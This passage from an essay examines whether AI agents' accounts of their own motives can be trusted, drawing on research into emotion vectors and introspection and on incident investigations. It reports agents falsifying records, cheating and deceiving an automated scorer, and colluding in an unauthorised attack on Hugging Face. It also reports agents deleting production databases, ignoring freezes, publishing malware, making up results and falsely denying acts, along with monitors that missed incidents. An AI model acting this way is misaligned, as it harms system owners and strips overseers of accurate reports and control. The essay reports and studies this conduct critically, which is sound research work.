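Anthropic does not say how many of the "desperate" transcripts were calm in tone, and the researchers induced the desperation pattern artificially. Desperation that arises from the task might show in the text more often. Still, the result is a reason not to train models to stop using emotional language. Anthropic warns that such training might leave the patterns in place and teach the model to mask them, and its researchers suggest monitoring the vectors directly.

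### Whether the vectors stand for emotions or situations

People tend to describe running out of options in the language of desperation. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that a pattern for "an agent with few options left" would therefore look much like a pattern for desperation. On this view, steering with "desperate" works because it partly changes how the model represents its situation.

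Peiris takes the composed cheating as evidence for this, reasoning that if desperation were the cause, the text should look desperate. This is not strong evidence, since people also do desperate things quietly. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In tests of destructive actions by agents, vectors for positive emotions made such actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions made them less common. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait rather than an emotion, also made them less common. Peiris argues that the negative-emotion and perfectionism vectors may both simply move the model into a situation that calls for care.

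Whatever the right name for these patterns, the result should make us more doubtful about "I panicked". Alarm seems to have made destructive actions, such as deleting a database, less likely in Mythos Preview. An agent running a destructive command may be in a state more like confidence. Replit's agent ran on a different model, so we can't infer from this result what happened there, but panic may well make an agent less likely to delete a database, even though a human reader would expect the opposite.

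Peiris also describes Mythos Preview trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction at a wrong answer hard to explain as an emotion. But a student who mistakenly thinks they have solved a problem is also satisfied, so the episode fits both accounts.

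A better test would use episodes in which Mythos Preview hid a violation of its rules. Anthropic's report describes patterns related to concealment and avoiding suspicion in these episodes, but gives no measurements of the emotion vectors. If the vectors did not change during them, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

Goldenberg and Gross object on different grounds. Fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and Goldenberg and Gross count these effects as part of the emotion. They see no such changes in Claude's processing, only a learned concept of fear that affects its output like any other feature of the context. They would accept that a machine had emotions if its processing changed in these ways.

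They infer the lack of reorganisation partly from the fixed structure of the model's computation. But the weight a language model gives to each earlier token depends on the model's activity, so researchers could measure whether steering with "afraid" makes it neglect part of its input. This would be useful even to someone who doesn't care what counts as an emotion, because an agent has a dangerous disposition if an alarming result makes it stop taking account of an instruction to change nothing.

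### Asking a model to rate its own state

Even if such patterns exist, a model's words might not match them. *Don't Ask* compared such patterns with self-ratings in eight fairly small models. For each of four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), the researchers had a model answer neutral questions under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad, and used the difference in its activity as a measure of the state. They checked that steering along these patterns changed the tone of the replies as expected. They then asked each model to rate its state from 0 to 9 at every turn of 100 conversations.

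The ratings were only weakly related to the model's measured state before the question. Even where the relationship was reliable, that state explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the state after the question. Asking the question moved the measured state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the model's last reply moved it just as far.

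Steering a model towards a state usually changed its rating in the expected direction, so the ratings had some connection to the model's internal states. But a rating often reflected a different state from the one the question asked about. Of the four measured states, the one asked about was the most closely related to the rating in 9 of 32 cases, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Similarly, a report of panic could depend on something inside the model other than panic.

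Larger models in the study did no better at this, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, and the leading chatbots are probably much larger. The measure may also capture the emotion a model expresses in its text more than any state behind it. Even then, the ratings would still seem inaccurate, because they barely tracked the tone of the reply the model had just written.

### A useless tool that made models report relief

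In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether a description alone could change models' reports of distress. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, each time with a new requirement. Nobody told them the task was impossible. With each action, they had to describe their current state in a word or two and rate their distress from 1 to 7.

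The models could also call a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state, but it only sent back a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their distress ratings by an average of 1.17 points. In one example, Gemini went from "stuck" and a rating of 6 to "ready to continue" and a rating of 4, although its task was no closer to completion. None of the 200 runs in the study succeeded.

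The models might have called the tool when their ratings were unusually high, and those ratings would have fallen anyway. In other runs, Szeider therefore gave the models a tool that only reported that the system was working.

| Model | Change after the "reset" tool | Change after the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
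| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

GPT-5.1's ratings had less room to fall, because they averaged only about 2 when it called the reset tool. The tool's description seems to have mattered most. When Szeider kept the description but made the tool's reply more neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. Telling the models to ignore such language and report only on the task did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Given this instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool.

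The models may have written what somebody would plausibly write after a reset, without anything relevant changing inside them. Or the description may have changed their internal state, and the lower ratings reported this accurately. Szeider compares the second possibility to a placebo, since a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill is telling the truth when they report it.

The experiment doesn't show which reading is right because it recorded only what the models wrote. Anthropic could check whether activation of Claude's "desperate" vector falls after the tool call, ideally before asking for a rating. Outsiders may be able to test this by measuring cheating. In Anthropic's coding tasks, steering towards "calm" reduced cheating, so if the useless tool really calms a model, the model might cheat less after using it. If the ratings fell but the rate of cheating didn't, the unfaithful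 reading would look more likely.

On either interpretation, a lower rating doesn't show whether the task is going better. An agent that reports feeling refreshed after a failed submission may fail again for the same reason.

### Planting a concept and asking whether the model notices

Studies of emotion have to rely on an imperfect measure of the state that the model is supposed to report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by planting the state himself. The aim was to test for *introspection*, meaning a report that an internal state causes and that the model does not infer from visible text. The method is known as *concept injection*:

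1. Lindsey recorded the model's activity after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after similar requests about other words. This gave a pattern for the concept.
2. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials he added the pattern while the model answered, and on others he added nothing.

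A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own text, for example from having written about bread.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. A false-alarm rate above 3% would probably have produced at least one false claim, so the model is at least about 7 times as likely to report a thought when one was injected as when none was. This is much better evidence than a chatbot's answer about its feelings usually provides. Adding the same patterns did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

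In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had affected its words without producing a correct report. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Users who ask an agent what went wrong are closer to this situation, because they don't know what to ask about.

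Even successful reports contained details nobody could verify, such as calling the thought "overly intense". Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up. A true statement about an internal event may therefore include invented feelings about it.

### Whether a model stands by a word it didn't choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent about a past action. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but he filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident.

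Lindsey repeated the exchange, adding the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the word appeared. The model was now less likely to deny that it had meant to say the word. In some cases it claimed that it had meant to, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the pattern for "bread" only after the word.

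So when the model judged whether it had meant the word, it relied partly on whether its earlier activity had prepared that word. This is some of the best evidence that a model's account of a past action can be based on more than the visible transcript.

This result is also a warning, because the model was wrong: it had not chosen the word, and it made up its reason for choosing it. Its false statement had a real internal cause. If an agent says that it meant to run a command, that claim may rest on its earlier activity, but the agent may invent the explanation that follows on the spot. "Meant to" is also a weak claim here, because it means only that the activity had prepared a word, which is much less than having a goal that guides a series of actions.

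### What the models may be detecting

In Lindsey's trials, the model's activity was unusual exactly when he had interfered with it. The model could therefore give a correct report by detecting that something was odd, even if it could not tell that someone had altered its activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated these possibilities by adding trials in which they left the activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

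Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. Yet they often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers gave them the option of answering that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen strongly favoured the answer that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its internal activity.

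They also re-examined a different line of research, in which models learn to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models, so success at this task does not show that models have privileged access to that activity.

Singh and colleagues count a model's report as introspection only if the model has a representation about its own state. It isn't enough for the state to cause the report. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and that it would often be right. Such a rule could still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether to trust a report, but it would also be triggered when a user has pushed the model with words. Roose and Kosinski both did that, so even reports from a model with a working rule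 of this kind could not have shown them much about what the model was like before they began.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a related limit when they injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its intelligible replies. At the best layer for naming, it named the right concept in only 13.9%. When it named the wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept was injected. "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess of Llama 3.1 405B.

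If the models could partly identify the injected content, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, which they compare with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves. When an agent that has just deleted a database says "panic", it may likewise be giving the first available answer for what went wrong, as the models did with "apple".

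Even the reports that something was unusual call for some caution. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes to such questions less often than to the question about an injected thought, so a readiness to agree with strange suggestions explains only part of the effect.

### How models detect an injection and why they may deny it

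Several studies in 2026 traced how these reports arise inside the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found two kinds of component in Gemma 3 27B. "Gates" push the model towards answering "no" by default. "Evidence carriers" respond to an injection and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". Naming the injected concept depends largely on other components in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting and naming can occur separately.

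Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, began to tell the difference only when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. Such training can therefore connect a model's words to its internal state, at least for one narrow kind of report.

Post-training also seems to make Gemma deny many injections that it can detect. When the researchers removed the pattern that makes the model refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A chatbot's standard statement that it has no inner states may therefore partly reflect a habit of refusal.

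*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept during one exchange and removed it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored activity. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. Activity in the middle and later layers indicated "yes" much more strongly after an injection, but the last few layers weakened the signal.

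When the researchers began by showing the model a document explaining how such introspection could work, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. So elicitation can also make a report more informative. But the same document reduced the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%, so there is no general method for getting honest answers.

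This Qwen model could also identify some concepts from a list of nine. With the best prompt, activity near the end of the model indicated "programming" in 99.9% of cases and "death" in 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". This seems to contradict the claim that models detect only that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting "death" may make the word itself more likely, without the model recognising where it came from.

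In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of naming by asking models where an injection had occurred. They gave three smaller models ten labelled tokens and altered the activity at one token or at none. On average, the models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of the altered trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Substituting the concept's name in the text, without an injection, did not produce this accuracy.

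These figures come from concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well. Some settings also produced many false alarms. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the unaltered trials.

Zou and colleagues found one group of components that affects whether the model reports a change and another that helps choose the location. Switching off the first group suppressed reports even when the second still carried the location. A model can therefore hold the right information and still answer "none". Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if an internal change causes the report. Singh and colleagues require more, so the two groups disagree partly about what "introspection" means.

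Researchers could test "I panicked" directly by combining this work with Anthropic's emotion vectors. They could steer an agent with the "afraid" vector just before it chooses a command, remove the steering, and later ask why it acted as it did. They would repeat this with no steering, and with a vector for something unlike panic, such as boredom. If the agent wrote "I panicked" equally often in all three conditions after the same mistake, its words would be no evidence that the "afraid" pattern had been active. If it wrote this mainly after steering with "afraid", its words would be some evidence of its earlier state. The researchers would still need to check whether the steering had changed the choice of command, because an agent could correctly report a state that had not contributed to the deletion.

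## How incident records and investigations infer intent

News outlets reported on Lemkin's posts about Replit, and their stories became entries in public databases of AI incidents. These entries summarize each case in a few sentences, usually without the transcript. If an entry states what an agent was trying to do, readers have little reason to doubt it.

### Two databases on the Replit deletion

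The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports about AI. According to its summary of the Replit incident, which is labelled "AI generated", the agent "fabricated data to cover up the error". This motive is doubtful because Lemkin had been complaining about fake data before he found the database empty. The summary states the motive as fact, whereas Tom's Hardware had written that the agent "apparently tried to cover up its misdemeanors".

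The entry also refers to "permanent data loss". The agent had told Lemkin that the loss was permanent, but the rollback showed that it was not. According to a note on the page, the information should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

*Incident 1152*, an entry in the human-edited AI Incident Database, describes the same events and uses "reportedly" three times in three sentences. It mentions the fake data and the false claim about rollback but gives no motive for either. The news stories filed under the entry are less restrained. One is headlined "AI Confesses and Admits to Ignoring Safety Protocols".

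An automatic classifier also labelled the incident "Unintentional". This doesn't strictly contradict the OECD entry, since an agent could delete data by accident and then hide the deletion. But "unintentional" is also a claim about intent, and nobody had tested it.

A lenient reading can go beyond the evidence just as easily. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent "mistakenly" deleted the data after misinterpreting a routine task. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent misunderstood its task, and the word "misinterpreting" doesn't convey that it searched for an access token.

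### How one study screened 3.4 million posts

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, skipped the news and collected incidents from social media. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They searched X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words for scheming or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chat. They then narrowed these down:

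| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap AI model removed clearly irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

To score 5, a post needed clear evidence, such as a screenshot, of behaviour whose scheming-related explanation was more plausible than an innocent one. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. "Scheming-related" is a broad label. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also count behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies.

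Under its instructions, the scoring model had to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors and score the AI's behaviour rather than the user's alarm. It also had to reject long role-plays about sentience or "breaking free" and behaviour that users had deliberately engineered. These rules would probably have excluded Kosinski's thread and Sydney's shadow-self speech.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model therefore scores posts much as an expert does, but both could be wrong about what happened because they saw only the posts.

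The test was also too small to detect a low rate of false alarms, which matters because the model scored 183,420 posts. If it wrongly passed one post in 1,000, it would produce about 180 false reports, or a fifth of the 895. A rate of one in 200 would produce nearly all of them. Nobody knows the true rate. A constant error rate wouldn't explain why the share of posts that passed roughly tripled between the first month and the last, but a change in what people posted might.

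Some entries depend on an agent's own account of its motives. In one, an agent recommended a design that kept it in a central role and, when its user confronted it, admitted to a "control bias". The study lists this under power-seeking. In another, an agent made up results to make a bug look fixed, and wrote that it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The made-up results may well be evidence, but the stated motive is no better supported than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. Some models readily explain choices they never made, so a model confronted with a suspicion may simply agree with it.

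Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that reasoning traces may not reflect what produced an action, and that incidents supported mainly by such traces need extra caution. Admissions that users get by confronting an agent need at least as much caution.

The researchers also had difficulty merging posts about the same event. They correctly counted 112 posts about an agent deleting a user's emails as one incident, but they counted five posts about Replit as five incidents. Two of these, from October and December 2025, describe the deletion of a production database, and the October post mentions a code freeze and more than 1,200 executive records. This was evidently Lemkin's case, which had happened in July, before the study period began. The error has a tiny effect on the total, but it shows how a famous case can be counted again when people post about it later.

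### How the count became a claim about behaviour

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't fully explain the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that models may have become more inclined to behave this way, or that people may have been using more agents or reporting incidents differently. They say their method can't distinguish these explanations because they don't know how many conversations passed without incident.

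The news site Common Dreams reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The study it covered could have found the same increase if people had run five times as many agents, with no change in how the typical agent behaved.

The OECD then recorded the study itself as an incident. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), reports "nearly 700 real-world cases" of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards and deceiving people. An agent's admission to an annoyed user can thus be counted in a study's total, which an international monitor can then record, and each step makes the original exchange harder to find.

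### The case against anecdotes and the reply that they are warnings

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, suggest that people add motives so easily because they tend to ascribe beliefs and desires to animals and machines that act somewhat like people. The tendency is stronger when a machine imitates human emotion. Their example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof but was being unknowingly cued by his trainer.

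A well-known story about GPT-4 has a similar problem. In tests before its release, the model reportedly tried to hire a worker through the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied that it was blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. The full prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much else the researcher supplied. Those details could matter, since Kosinski's thread looked quite different once people knew what role he had given the model.

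They also object to words that assume a conclusion. One study counted how often models "hacked" a game of chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which is clearly not ordinary play. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Under that definition, a move that was simply bad could count as a hack.

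Other papers report that models "know" when someone is testing them, because the models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes knows whether its own computer is indoors. The comparison is a little unfair, since the photo program does nothing with its location, while a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. Researchers would have to show that change in behaviour separately.

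Their standard for "deception" is useful for incident records. A system deceives someone only if it internally represents the truth while giving them false information. Until somebody has shown this, an entry should say only that the agent gave false information.

One objection to this position is that waiting for controlled experiments before acting may be reckless if scheming could be catastrophic. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their incidents to near misses in aviation, which airlines record because a rise in small failures can be an early sign of a crash. They also see the incidents as a source of hypotheses that researchers can test. For example, coding agents repeatedly pushed code to live systems after being told not to, perhaps because specialised training had given them something like a goal of writing and releasing code.

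Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. An observer can't tell from one bad call whether the player cheated or made a mistake, but would need to know which to predict what the player will do in the next match. They add that the seriousness of a possible outcome shouldn't change anyone's assessment of the evidence.

Both sides can be right, because deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to investigate. If an anecdote leaves a 2% chance that a widely used agent has a dangerous tendency, a week of testing may well be worthwhile. But the probability is still 2%, so it is a mistake to record the tendency in a database as established, even if the warning was useful.

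The study's only incident with a score of 8 shows how strong anecdotal evidence can be. After a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to matplotlib, a widely used software package, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The rejected contribution and the post were both public, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for anything like the post. This evidence does not depend on the agent's own explanation. The agent may have written the post to get the code accepted, or it may have been imitating the angry posts that rejected programmers sometimes write. Rerunning the agent in a situation where someone else had already accepted the code would help to distinguish these explanations.

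### What METR inferred from agents' messages and reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first said the agents did so to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated the agents' behaviour and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed instead to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

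Two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning traces. By matching messages to transcripts, they could compare what an agent told others with what it wrote in its reasoning and what it did.

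The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer the test expected, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Stolen solutions would therefore have given them little, but the agents attacked anyway. This comes close to the test for intention that Ward and colleagues propose, because the behaviour continued when its supposed goal was already largely secured.

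The agents thought they lacked a way past the scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained the answer. Most of their messages before the attack were about ways around this check. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents' actions therefore make sense only in light of a false belief, which an investigator who saw only the actions could easily have missed.

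These messages are better evidence of motive than a confession because the agents wrote them before and during the attack, no investigator had asked for them, and other agents acted on them. The agents wanted to mislead the automated scorer, and METR found falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts. But the falsifications it found were small tests, and the agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning traces.

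About 700 agents joined the attack. Of 533 that had already been on the board for some hours, more than 90% took part. Their traces show that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help their shared effort at cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents had earlier risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is evidence against the idea that each cared only about its own score.

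Another possible explanation is that the agents took requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The 700 agents were also reading the same board, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. The figures are good evidence of what such agents do once others have started, but weaker evidence of what one would do alone.

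Because the records were so extensive, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent gave a malicious software change an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators also had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't rerun it under different conditions.

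Investigators can sometimes infer an agent's purpose without seeing any of its words. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) describes how the research lab Transluce studied traffic records from an outside web service. The records showed an agent repeatedly trying to get the same government statistics. A goal of getting those statistics explains the sequence well, and OpenAI confirmed three of the break-in attempts that Transluce had identified. But traffic records can't show whether an agent understood that it lacked permission.

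### How Anthropic revised its account of Claude

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to this error, because Claude repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning traces.

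In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which also covered a fourth incident. In it, the company regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Taking Claude's statements at face value had made the model look better than it should have, and was the same error as believing an alarming confession.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence correctly, but something about the situation led it to interpret it differently.

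The company also paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers, but this later fell close to zero. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note, and 13% of the time otherwise. When asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. These answers can't all be accurate reports of one belief.

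The most informative experiments changed the evidence and reran the model from the same point. When the researchers added signs that the target was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, as often as before. If the model had acted only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

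When one added line stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original method, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. So it was not simply indifferent to real harm. It seems to have needed proof before it would stop, and to have explained away weaker evidence.

Another experiment found a cause that did not appear in any trace. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps after reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started. The same effect might explain why Replit's agent ignored the freeze, but nobody has tested this.

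The same kind of experiment supported Claude Opus 4.7's explanation. In its trace, the model acknowledged that the target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its stated assumption therefore did affect what it did, although attacking without checking that assumption was still reckless.

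An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from nearby points, it usually continued. A single run is therefore weak evidence of a model's intentions, even when the model appears to show restraint.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools for reading the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic warns that these tools can produce made-up results.

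Anthropic was investigating its own product, and METR has since agreed to carry out an independent inquiry. Still, the September assessment is harsher than the July one, which makes it more credible. Oddly, Anthropic still trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers most, on the grounds that researchers have more experience with them, even though its own results give reasons to rank the reruns higher. One of its automated monitors also missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

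### Why denials need the same checks

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a case in which Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website and then released the site. When the user confronted it, Claude claimed the user had written the message.

Anyone who relied on Claude's answer would have blamed the user. A false denial doesn't by itself prove that an agent is hiding something. Claude may have lied, or it may have confused two speakers in one long text. Long sessions can also exceed what a model can take in, so it may no longer have the record of an act when somebody asks about it.

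If an agent denies an act, an investigator could put the record of the act back into its input and ask again. If the agent then admitted the act, a missing record would be the more likely explanation for the earlier denial. If it kept denying the act, the investigator could vary the consequences of admitting it. Denials that appeared mainly when an admission would end the task would be evidence that the agent was denying the act to serve a goal.

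### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A prompted statement | GPT-4's escape plan | The model can write such text, and the same prompt may produce it again |
| An unprompted statement | Sydney's declaration of love | A tendency to write such text, if it recurs in other conversations; a reason to test behaviour |
| An account after the act | The Replit agent's "I panicked" | A suggestion to check against the log; very little about motive |
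| Reasoning before the act | The OpenAI agents' traces | What the model wrote down as a reason at the time; stronger if changing that reason changes the act |
| Repeated behaviour | Coding agents that keep ignoring freezes | A disposition to act this way in similar conditions, possibly with no goal behind it |
| Behaviour that changes when the supposed goal is removed | An agent that stops closing programs once its server is fast | Intent, if the change appears over many runs and nothing else has changed |
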